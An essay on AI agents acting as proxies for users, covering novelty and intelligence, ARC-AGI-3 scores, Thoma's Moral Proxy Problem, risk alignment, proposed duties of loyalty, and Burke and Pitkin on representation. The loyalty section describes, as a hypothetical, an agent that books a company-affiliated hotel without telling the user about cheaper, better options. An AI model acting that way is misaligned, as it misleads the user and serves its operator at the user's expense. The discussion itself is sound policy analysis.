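Some systems that long counted as artificial intelligence were not designed to handle new situations. Expert systems, which became popular in the 1980s, apply rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. Wang lists them among the techniques by which other computer scientists identify AI. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, a guide for engineers, Molina (2026) uses them as an example of an intelligent system, alongside autonomous robots and agents built on language models.

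This usage is weaker evidence than it looks. Molina notes that it is circular to call a system intelligent because it uses AI methods, since those methods got their name from the aim of producing intelligent behaviour. Wang separates a *dictionary definition*, which records how people use a term, from a *working definition*, which sets a goal for research. He takes the dictionary definition of AI to be what AI researchers have been doing. Expert systems are AI by that definition, but it doesn't follow that they show any intelligence of their own. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) praises Wang's argument as thoughtful but prefers a broader definition.

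A better argument against requiring novelty is that intelligence means being good at reaching goals, whether or not they are new. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", as quoted in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Molina similarly describes a system as acting rationally if it chooses the actions that maximise its success given the information it has, so a chess player who wins more games is, in that respect, more intelligent.

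On this view, a system that books ten thousand ordinary flights without a mistake is intelligent. Most travellers would prefer it to one that handles strikes very well but gets the dates wrong.

That is a fair account of what customers want, but a system can be competent for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A program can play perfect noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, and Chollet points out that it never has to generalise. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually may only require trying every possible answer. They would use the word "intelligence" for learning to solve it quickly.

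Some people suspect that critics keep raising the standard for machine intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that no single task could have settled the question, unless that task was to learn a broad range of new ones.

Novelty is useful mainly as evidence. When a system does well on a task that neither it nor its developers had seen, we can rule out that somebody gave it the answer. Users also rely on a system's ability to handle new situations when they delegate a task because they can't list everything that might happen.

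### Lovelace's objection

An older argument denies that machines can do anything new. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Alan Turing took up the objection a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He answered that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. A critic could attribute this surprise more to Turing than to the machines, but Turing thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians especially, that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every rule in a program and still not foresee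 what the rules will produce.

Surprise alone doesn't prove much, since a program with a bug also surprises its author. Turing's proposal for learning machines is a stronger reply. He suggested building a simple machine and educating it like a child, and he expected its teacher would often have very little idea what was going on inside it. The developers of today's models are in much the same position. They choose the training data and method, but they don't specify what the model should do when, for example, a strike cancels a flight.

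Lovelace's wording still describes a real difficulty, but the difficulty now lies with the person giving the order. The traveller did not know how to tell the AI agent what to do about a strike, because the traveller hadn't thought about strikes.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

The best-known tests of performance on unfamiliar tasks grew out of Chollet's paper. In the original version, ARC, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. They don't require language or facts about the world, which a system trained on a lot of text could look up.

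ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with short turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying actions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

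When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in its best run. In a run at its maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand to record each game's rules and plan its moves.

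The size of that jump is uncertain because the launch scores and the later ones may not be strictly comparable. ARC Prize first compared systems with the second-best human player, then switched to the median, which is an easier target. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline was so tight that one unlucky early choice could ruin a score.

The software around the model also greatly affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the two settings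 on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The latest results, from December, show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With provider adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, the best entry in the annual competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

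Even a clever person would do badly at these games if they forgot each move after making it, so the adapter scores seem a reasonable guide to what the models can do. The standard scores are better for comparing companies.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Chollet saw only two positions on it. One was that general AI is possible and will eventually solve games that ordinary people can solve. The other was that AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. The second position is now very hard to defend for tasks of this kind.

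"Of this kind" is an important limit, because the developers know the format of the hidden test games well, even though they have not seen the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available model and no internet access. Its AI agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. No part of the system trains on the test games, so it learns about each game only by playing it. But Frieder designed the whole routine for playing unknown games with hidden rules, so in Chollet's terms the type of task was not new to the developer, even though each game was.

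ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, so they don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". It doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, and it is preparing a new test that will require systems to come up with new ideas.

### A power cut and a proof

Roads are much less predictable than puzzle games, so the makers of driverless cars specify an *operational design domain*, which Molina describes as the limits of place, weather, traffic and so on within which the system is guaranteed to operate correctly. A situation outside that domain may still have been foreseen. If a car's domain excludes snow, its designers thought of snow and decided that the car shouldn't drive in it.

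On 20 December 2025 a large power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service. According to Waymo, the cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of dark junctions that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision, and with so many lights out, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

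Waymo had anticipated that a car might encounter a dark traffic light, but apparently not that a whole fleet would request human help with dark lights at the same time. Requesting help is sensible for one car, but here it contributed to blocking the streets. It was always clear where the passengers wanted to go, and the only difficulty was how to get there.

When the goal is completely clear, as it is in mathematics, an AI system can solve problems that nobody has solved before. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture states that any network without a "bridge", meaning a line whose removal would disconnect part of the network, has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had looked for a proof since the 1970s, so the solution was new to everyone, including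 the model and its developers.

The result is highly novel, and all of the novelty is in how the model reached it. The conjecture defines what a proof has to establish, and any competent mathematician can check whether a proposed proof does so. The model did not have to work out what the people who posed the problem would have accepted. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attaches a similar condition to the year's other mathematical breakthroughs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, saying that AI can work through open problems once somebody has formalised them.

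### What the traveller would want

The stranded traveller's AI agent faces almost the reverse of a mathematical problem, because the train is easy to find. A system that can prove a fifty-year-old conjecture could doubtless also find a night bus with two changes, or a flight from a city across the border. But the agent could find all of these routes and still not know whether this particular traveller would want the train.

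One could reply that the traveller's wishes are just another thing for the system to find out. Molina notes that the user could count as part of the system's environment, in which case working out what the traveller wants would be like working out the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game. This reply has some merit, since a system that learns quickly will probably learn a person's preferences quickly too, and researchers can test how well AI systems predict individual choices.

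But a game has the same goal for every player, whereas the lawyer due in court and the student short of money would want different things from the same instruction. The game also gives feedback, since a player who completes a level moves on to the next, while an offline traveller gives none until the agent has spent the money. An AI agent can therefore solve every practical problem of the journey and still buy the student a ticket that only the lawyer would have wanted.

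## What does it mean for an AI system to stand in for a human decision, and whose decision is it?

When an AI agent buys a train ticket for a traveller, it acts in the traveller's name as well as in their place, and the railway treats the purchase as the traveller's. The payment comes from the traveller's card, their name is on the ticket, and the inspector on the train won't ask whether a person or an AI bought it.

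In *A Proxy Culture*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2015) defines a proxy as something that both "stands for" and can "stand in for" someone or something else. Standing for a person means representing or referring to them, as a name or a photograph does, while standing in for them means doing something in their place. A photograph of a traveller stands for the traveller but can't buy a ticket, so it is only a sign. Floridi's example of the opposite case is chicory coffee, which takes the place of coffee without referring to it. People could drink it without knowing that coffee exists.

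*Avatars as Proxies* (Sweeney, 2023) applies the two conditions to people. Someone who keeps your place in a queue stands in for you but doesn't stand for you, and nobody could reasonably hold you responsible for what they do there. But if Bill sends John to vote for him at the community council, John is a full proxy and his vote counts as Bill's. If John starts a fight at the meeting, that is his own doing, because the arrangement covers only the vote. The arrangement also depends on other people recognising it. If the councillors come to think of John as a member in his own right, the proxy relationship can fail even though he still votes faithfully for Bill.

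A business dealing with an AI agent may not realise that the agent is representing someone. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that an AI agent currently presents the login details its user gave it, so a website takes it for the user. A railway, for example, can't refuse a request that goes beyond what a traveller delegated, because it can't tell that the traveller delegated anything. Floridi's view that people who deal with a proxy can still perceive the difference between it and whatever it replaces may not hold in such cases.

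### Four ways of acting for someone

People use the word "proxy" for several arrangements, and the answer to "whose decision is it?" changes from one to the next.

An *executor* carries out a decision that the principal has already made. Suppose a patient has told her healthcare proxy that she wants to donate her organs. The proxy's job is to report that wish, whatever the proxy thinks of organ donation. Sweeney describes such a person as a conduit who, in a sense, makes no decision. An AI agent that buys the 7.15 flight because the traveller asked for it is also an executor, and the decision is plainly the traveller's.

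A *delegate* receives the choice itself, within limits. A shareholder's proxy told to "vote as you think best" is a delegate, and so is an AI agent allowed to pick any refundable flight under 400 euros. The principal decides to delegate and sets the limits, and the delegate decides the rest. If the agent's choice is sensible and within those limits, nobody has to show that the traveller would have picked the same flight.

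A *surrogate* tries to choose what the principal would have chosen, a standard that lawyers and doctors call substituted judgement. (Floridi uses "surrogate" in almost the opposite sense, for things like chicory coffee.) In Sweeney's example, doctors ask a healthcare proxy whether a patient's body can go to medical science, which the proxy and patient never discussed. The patient's support for organ donation suggests yes, but their wish for a traditional funeral suggests no. The proxy has to weigh these and set aside their own preferences. A surrogate can stay within the mandate and still get the answer wrong, because success depends on matching a choice the principal never made.

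A proxy can also be an *extension* of a human's agency. This describes whose action results, however the proxy chooses, so an AI agent could be both a delegate and an extension. Thoma calls a machine that extends human agency in this way a "moral proxy", citing the philosopher Jason Millar. Millar's *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) criticises the view that artefacts are morally neutral, often expressed as "guns don't kill people". An implanted heart defibrillator is a counterexample. While it is on, it automatically tries to restart the patient's heart. If the patient has decided against resuscitation, a doctor who leaves it on has overruled that decision, and the device will carry out the doctor's choice.

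Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, whom Thoma quotes, describe computer systems as "tethered to humans". Such systems can still have considerable independence. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that some AI systems are agents in a thin sense, because they represent their surroundings, have goals, and act when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, represents the position on the board and aims to win. Köhler classes such systems with animals and small children as "minimal agents", which can act but lack the capacities needed for moral responsibility. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had argued that people and AI systems act together as collaborators. Köhler replies that the systems lack what collaboration requires, and that people use them as instruments, much as they use animals. A shepherd, for example, gathers sheep by using a dog that makes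 many choices of its own.

The dog has one shepherd, but an AI agent gets its goal from the traveller and most of its default behaviour from a company that runs the same software for many other people. If it extends somebody's agency, that could be the traveller's or the company's.

### The Moral Proxy Problem

Thoma calls this the Moral Proxy Problem. An AI system could be a *user's proxy*, which decides from the standpoint of the individual it serves, such as the owner of a self-driving car. Or it could be a *designer's proxy*, which decides from the standpoint of those who set the behaviour of many systems at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. (Her own terms are "low-level" and "high-level" agents.)

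A car's owner and its manufacturer have different decisions in mind. The owner thinks about one emergency on one road, while the manufacturer has to think about every similar emergency its cars will ever face, because the same programming covers them all.

Often it makes little difference whether a car stands in for its owner or its manufacturer. If owners could choose their own cars' ethical settings, each might pick a selfish one, even though all of them would prefer every car to be more altruistic. The owners therefore have their own reasons to accept a common setting, and a well-meaning manufacturer would have chosen much the same one. But Thoma argues that even where the cars don't affect each other, the right response to an emergency can depend on whether it happens once or a thousand times whenever the outcome is uncertain, which is nearly always.

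Thoma's argument depends on people's attitudes to risk. Many people would take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. This may be because the first £100 does them more good than the next £200 would. In that case, they could still be maximising the expected *value* of the outcome, just not the expected number of pounds. Thoma is interested in what she calls "pure" risk aversion, where someone prefers the safe option even though every unit of the good counts the same. Lives are a clean test, since the third life saved is worth as much as the first.

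In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A centre that maximises the expected number of lives saved must take the gamble, because it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators with time to reflect would choose to save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who isn't convinced, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble still has the higher expected value, at 1.02 lives, but it is very hard to say what would be wrong with choosing the certain rescue.

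Now suppose that a designer must settle 100 such choices in advance. The outcomes are independent, and the centre must make the same choice every time. Always taking the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling at 50% saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5%. The chance is about 0.04%, because this happens only if the gamble succeeds 33 times or fewer. From the designer's standpoint, always choosing the certain rescue now looks unreasonable.

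Thoma doesn't carry the 34% version over to repeated cases, but the same calculation works for it. The table gives the results for both.

| Number of cases | Saved by the certain rescue | Expected from gambling at 50% | Chance that gambling at 50% saves fewer | Expected from gambling at 34% | Chance that gambling at 34% saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.02 | 66% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% | 10.2 | 54% |
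| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% | 102 | 46% |

If the gamble has a 50% chance of success, repeating it nearly removes the risk. At 34%, the designer could gamble 100 times and still have an almost even chance of saving fewer people, and it would take more than 30,000 cases to bring that chance below 0.5%. Thoma does say that the designer has to control "sufficiently many" decisions, but how many is sufficient depends on how much better the gamble is on average. The makers of self-driving cars might face 30,000 dilemmas of this kind, but a rescue service may never face that many.

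Thoma's other example is a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway, approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person trips into its path and dies. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car from behind crashes into it, killing the two people in that other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, but Thoma thinks that many people would stay, to rule out killing two people.

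That intuition seems weaker than the one about the rescue. A driver who stays in lane is three times as likely to kill somebody, and plenty of drivers would surely think of that first. But Thoma's argument only requires that staying be a reasonable choice for one driver. If it is, the manufacturer's standpoint is very different. Over 100,000 such moments, cars that always stay in lane kill 300 people on average, with about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250. Cars that always change lanes kill 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

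Both examples assume that the system's probabilities are correct, and this matters more for a designer than for a driver. Human drivers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A fleet of cars runs the same software, so if the software underestimates how fast other cars are approaching, it does so in all 100,000 cases. If the true chance of a crash from behind were 0.2%, the policy of changing lanes would kill 400 people on average, more than staying in lane would. Doubt about the estimates therefore gives a designer a reason for caution after all, though it is a different kind of caution from that of Thoma's human drivers.

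### Why one decision can't have both standpoints

Thoma denies that an AI system can act for its user and its designers together when someone has to specify the system's decision. In the lane-changing case, a car acting as a proxy for a cautious owner should stay in its lane, while one acting for the manufacturer should change lanes.

She considers the popular idea that agency is "distributed" among designers, users and machines. It might help settle who should answer for a crash, although she has doubts even about that. But a programmer can't use it to decide whether the problem to solve is one emergency or 100,000. Negotiation doesn't avoid the difficulty either, since owners, manufacturers and regulators would first have to agree on which of these problems they were negotiating about.

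The manufacturer also can't tell cautious owners that they will be better off under the common policy. When the choice is between selfish and altruistic settings, each owner gains if everybody else's car behaves better. In Thoma's cases, the odds facing one car stay the same whatever the other 99,999 do, so the common policy only replaces the choice a cautious owner would have made.

Someone could object on behalf of the people who need rescuing. Suppose you are one of the four people the team might save, but you don't know which. If the team always chooses the certain rescue, you have a 25% chance of being saved. If it gambles, you have a 75% chance of being at the accident it goes to and then a 50% chance of being rescued, so your overall chance is 37.5%. You would want the team to gamble, even if the choice came up only once.

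This doesn't refute Thoma, because the system acts for the coordinator it replaced or for its designers, not for the victims. But it suggests that the victims bear the losses from the coordinator's caution, so we have less reason to respect that caution than a person's caution about their own money.

Thoma concludes that we have to settle on one standpoint "in any given context", so the same car could be the user's proxy in some matters and the designer's in others. For example, the owner might choose between the fast route and the cheap one, while the manufacturer decides when to change lanes.

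### What each answer costs

The main argument for treating an AI system as the user's proxy is liberal neutrality, the principle that powerful institutions shouldn't impose one view on questions on which reasonable people disagree. How much risk to take seems to be such a question. A company could respect the disagreement by giving each user a setting for caution, alongside any settings for ethics. People who favour such settings often call the alternative paternalistic. Thoma points out that overriding someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make, so people who make this complaint are assuming what they need to show.

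Users also *feel* responsible. They decided to switch the machine on, they may be in danger themselves, and they are more likely than any designer to see the accident and live with the memory. Often someone has told them to watch the machine. Feeling responsible for a choice they didn't control and would have rejected is a considerable burden.

But if every car followed its owner's caution, more people would almost certainly die, about 100 more for every 100,000 of the lane-changing emergencies Thoma describes. Regulators would have to accept this and not step in. Thoma thinks people who defend treating the car as its user's proxy have not acknowledged this consequence and may find it difficult to accept.

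The case for the designer's proxy starts from those aggregate outcomes. It also fits the facts about control, because designers do make thousands of decisions at once, and to build a cautious user's proxy they would have to ignore deaths they can foresee. Another reason is luck. Two people may buy the same car and use it the same way, and only one of them ever meets a stumbling pedestrian. It seems unfair to hold that owner responsible for an outcome that could have happened to either of them, which is a reason to place the responsibility, and with it the standpoint, with the designer.

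But a designer's proxy will sometimes do things that no thoughtful person in its position would have done. It will often save nobody when it could have saved somebody for certain. It also gives companies or governments control over choices that used to be spread among millions of people, which Thoma calls "a significant restructuring of our moral landscape".

She doesn't say which side should win, but she thinks engineers have mostly picked one without noticing. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational system as one that maximises its expected performance, so it takes any gamble with a better average. That makes sense for a designer's proxy but often not for a user's. It is harder to say what attitude to risk a language-model agent has, because its developers may never have written down a value in euros for a late arrival.

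Each side seems stronger in a different kind of case. When the risk falls on strangers, as it does on the dual carriageway, an owner's preference for caution is a poor reason to let more of them die. In the traveller's case, suppose the AI agent can buy the 460-euro train ticket now or take an 80% chance that someone will return a cheaper one. A company with a million customers could show that waiting saves money on average. But the lawyer who misses the hearing doesn't benefit from what other customers saved, and buying the expensive ticket would have harmed nobody.

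### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask the same question about AI agents, with funding from OpenAI. They start with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre one. An AI agent that knew everything about their tastes but nothing about their attitudes to risk would choose wrongly for one of them.

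Kate is the more typical of the two. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a set of experiments with small lotteries in which between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and at most 29% were risk-neutral.

They offer developers two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developers set or tightly limit, and the user chooses it for its results. This use of "proxy" is narrower than Thoma's, since she would also count the off-the-shelf tool as a proxy, but for its designers.

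Clatterbuck and colleagues regard lawyers and personal assistants, but not doctors or travel agents, as representatives, because other people take them to be acting in the client's place. By that standard, an AI agent that only finds trains for a lawyer is a tool. If it also writes to the court to say that the lawyer will be late, it becomes a representative, and a reckless or timid message would misrepresent the lawyer.

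If people value their own attitude to risk for itself, an AI agent should defer to its user's attitude. If they value it only as a way of getting other things, the agent may use whatever strategy works best. Imagine that your financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings on something very risky and wins, leaving you slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If you care only about the money, you have lost nothing. If you also care about not having your savings gambled with, the adviser has deprived you of something.

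Deferring to someone isn't always straightforward, because an adviser may have to choose between that person's conflicting worries. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab with hypothetical investment results for 1970 to 2014. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The maximum loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one. Someone who is cautious about every investment may therefore end up with much less to live on in old age, which they presumably also worried about.

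The savings example also shows that Thoma's problem applies to fewer cases. A user who faces a long series of similar gambles has the same reason as a designer to look at the total. An AI agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a year for the same customer can reasonably go by averages, even as that customer's proxy. The two standpoints conflict most over high-stakes choices that are rare for any one user, such as those involving road emergencies or the only train that reaches the court in time.

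Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between full deference to the user and none. Developers could match the AI agent's attitudes to its user's but exclude unreasonable ones, or start the agent neutral and let it move part of the way towards the user's attitudes. They could match it to people in the user's demographic group, or offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes. Users would have even less say if developers fixed one attitude for restaurants and another for investments, or a single attitude for everything.

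Some of these look like the combination that Thoma rules out, but each decision is still made from only one standpoint. For example, an AI agent that defers to its user within limits seems to serve both parties, and developers' published rules for how their models should behave often work this way. If the user's caution is within the limits, the agent follows it and the designer accepts a worse total. If not, the designer overrules the user. This is a sensible way to divide decisions between the two standpoints.

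Developers also need a default for users whose attitudes to risk they don't know. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone choosing for such a person should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. If the seatbelts in the back of your car are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but you don't need permission to fix the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues are not sure about this asymmetry. A financial planner who is too cautious deprives the client of future income, and they see no reason why that loss should matter much less than losing money the client already has.

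Buchak's rule is also hard to apply to the traveller's case, because it isn't clear which option is the cautious one. The safe choice for the lawyer is to buy the train ticket at once, while for the student with 410 euros in the bank it is to keep the money. Telling an AI agent to be cautious doesn't help if it doesn't know which loss its user is afraid of.

Letting users choose between tools would avoid some of this guesswork. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a developer that offers several travel assistants, from very cautious to risk-neutral, and publishes how many flights each one misses, how long its users wait in airports and how much they spend. The traveller could then have chosen an attitude to risk before going offline. Such records are easy to collect for a few fixed products but much harder to provide for an AI agent that adapts to each user, because its behaviour with other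 people is weak evidence of how it will treat a new user.

### Divided loyalty

The designers in Thoma's examples consider aggregate outcomes to save more lives, not to benefit themselves. Companies that build AI agents for consumers usually also want to make money, which raises a different worry about whose interests the agents serve.

*AI loyalty*, a paper that discusses voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, defines AI systems as loyal to the extent that their design minimises conflicts of interest and makes the remaining ones transparent. It argues that many systems have built-in conflicts that subtly benefit their creators or funders, and that the law doesn't hold these systems to the standard it sets for a doctor or a lawyer.

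AI agents make such conflicts harder to notice. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine one that books a more expensive hotel because it is affiliated with the company, without telling the user about cheaper places with better reviews. They also give a real example, Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products from other websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of a broader assistant called Alexa for Shopping. They object that Amazon has an incentive to steer purchases and that customers can't find out how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, though they don't show that Amazon steers anyone's purchases.

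Genasci Smith and colleagues think telling users about the conflict isn't enough. A user who delegates a hotel booking may never see the alternatives, so they have less chance to be suspicious of the agent's choice than a shopper who sees ten hotels on a screen. They therefore want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, on the companies that develop and operate AI agents. The duty can't fall on the software, which is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Existing agency law probably wouldn't impose it on the companies either, because it requires the principal to have direct control over whoever acts for them.

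Under their proposal, a company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an AI agent's choices, such as referral fees. It could not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests. It could use the data it gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. It would need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only while an AI agent acts on authority that a user delegated, and would start in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would also ban benefiting the provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

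Such a duty may be hard to enforce. Writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Kolt (2026) considers incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping a human representative honest. Each might fail with AI agents, whose decisions can be impossible to interpret and happen at enormous speed and scale. An employer can offer an assistant a bonus for saving money, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for software. Testing could help. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents a legal framework, commissioned by a Stanford project on loyalty, for evaluating AI agents.

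A duty of loyalty would deal with the case of the affiliated hotel, but it wouldn't settle Thoma's question. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to act "in the best interests of their users", but what is best for a company's users as a group may not be best for the one whose ticket the AI agent is buying. Even a company that takes no commission from any railway has to decide whether its AI agent should buy at once or wait for a cheaper ticket.

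## Can a proxy use its own judgement and still be a proxy?

Once the strike has cancelled the flights, an AI agent can help the traveller only by using its judgement. A short argument seems to show that an AI agent that does this is no longer the traveller's proxy:

1. A proxy's decision must be its principal's decision.
2. In a situation that the principal did not anticipate, the principal has decided nothing.
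3. Where the principal has decided nothing, whoever decides is making a decision of their own.
4. Therefore, whoever decides in such a situation is not acting as a proxy.

If this is right, the AI agent is a proxy while it compares refundable flights, but as soon as it considers the train it becomes something else, perhaps an adviser that can also make purchases.

The argument also applies to foreseeable situations, though. The traveller decided nothing about the 7.15 or the 9.40, and there is nothing surprising about a timetable. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that picks the 7.15 is not a proxy, and neither is a shareholder's proxy who may "vote as you think best". The argument is an objection to discretion of any kind. Somebody could accept this and reserve the word "proxy" for executors, who only carry out what the principal has decided. But that would only stipulate how to use the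 word, and it would exclude most of the people we call proxies.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "the principal's decision", which can mean a decision the principal made or one that counts as the principal's. When Bill sends John to vote at the community council, John's vote counts as Bill's even if Bill has never heard of the motion. Premise 1 is false of John in the first sense. It is true in the second sense, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, because John can make up his own mind and still cast Bill's vote.

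Premise 2 is also too strong. The traveller had not decided anything about trains, but the instruction shows that they wanted to arrive and cared about the price, which counts heavily against a 1,900-euro taxi. After most surprises, many of the principal's wishes still apply, and in this case they narrow the choice without settling it.

One party's decision doesn't count as another's just because other people treat it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the philosopher Wendy Salkin's view that an audience can treat someone as speaking for a group that never chose them, sometimes without that person's knowledge. Salkin denies that this amounts to authorisation. Similarly, a railway may charge a traveller's card for a ticket that the traveller never authorised anyone to buy.

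### Burke and the voters of Bristol

In 1774, Bristol's voters elected two members of parliament who disagreed about what a member owes the voters. One said that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. The other, the political thinker Edmund Burke, told them in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He would give their wishes great weight but would not accept binding instructions. He argued that legislation is a matter of reason, and that it makes no sense to decide before the discussion, or for the people who decide to be 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments.

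That last point applies to the AI agent, which has information about the strike and the 460-euro train that the traveller lacks. If the agent follows the traveller's instruction exactly, it will leave the traveller stranded.

Political theorists call Burke's kind of representative a *trustee* and the kind he rejected a *delegate*. So far, "delegate" has meant someone with discretion, so "bound delegate" is a clearer name for someone who must follow instructions. A bound delegate follows the voters' expressed preferences, while a trustee acts on their own judgement of what is best.

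Burke is a poor model for an AI agent in another way. He told Bristol's voters that once elected he was a member of parliament, not "member of Bristol", and should pursue the good of the whole nation. A travel assistant that took this view might give the traveller's seat to a stranger who needed it more.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks the usual contrast between trustees and delegates merges several questions. These include whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions, such as the prospect of losing an election. An AI agent could therefore rely on its own judgement, as Burke did, and still aim only at the traveller's good. The incompatibility argument is unclear about this difference because "deciding for itself" can mean using its own judgement or acting for its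 own benefit, and only the second plainly conflicts with being a proxy.

Pitkin (1967) argues in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke thought political representatives represent interests that exist objectively, regardless of what people think of them. A well-informed member of parliament might know better than most voters whether a law would damage Bristol's trade, so Burke could also judge without asking them. But expertise about railways can't reveal whether this traveller would rather have 60 euros or arrive on time.

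### Pitkin on acting for someone else

Hanna Pitkin's book is the usual starting point for modern discussions of representation. She rejects the idea that a representative should do whatever the principal would do. She imagines standing in at a financial conference for a man called Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would panic at the figures and probably make the wrong decision, and his representative surely has no duty to do the same. So the representative must be guided by either what Jones would want or what would be good for him, and these can differ.

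Taken literally, the standard of substituted judgement would require the AI agent to reproduce the traveller's mistakes. If the traveller tends to panic and hail the nearest taxi when plans change, an AI agent that predicted this perfectly would order the 1,900-euro taxi.

Pitkin thinks that both sides of the dispute between trustees and bound delegates are right about what "representation" means. To represent people is to make them present when they are literally absent. A representative with no independence is only passing on a message, not really acting on the principal's behalf. But if the principal's wishes have no influence, the principal isn't present in any sense. The representative must therefore "really act", while the principal must in some sense be acting through the representative. Pitkin concludes that there must be no "serious persistent conflict" between the two.

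Pitkin's account covers unanticipated situations. The principal need not have expressed a wish, or even formed one, but must be capable of forming one. The representative must always be ready to respond to such a wish, but need not be responding all the time. She says that this leaves room for leadership and for action in new situations and emergencies. An AI agent that works without continuous input could meet this condition, provided the traveller can still correct it after coming back online.

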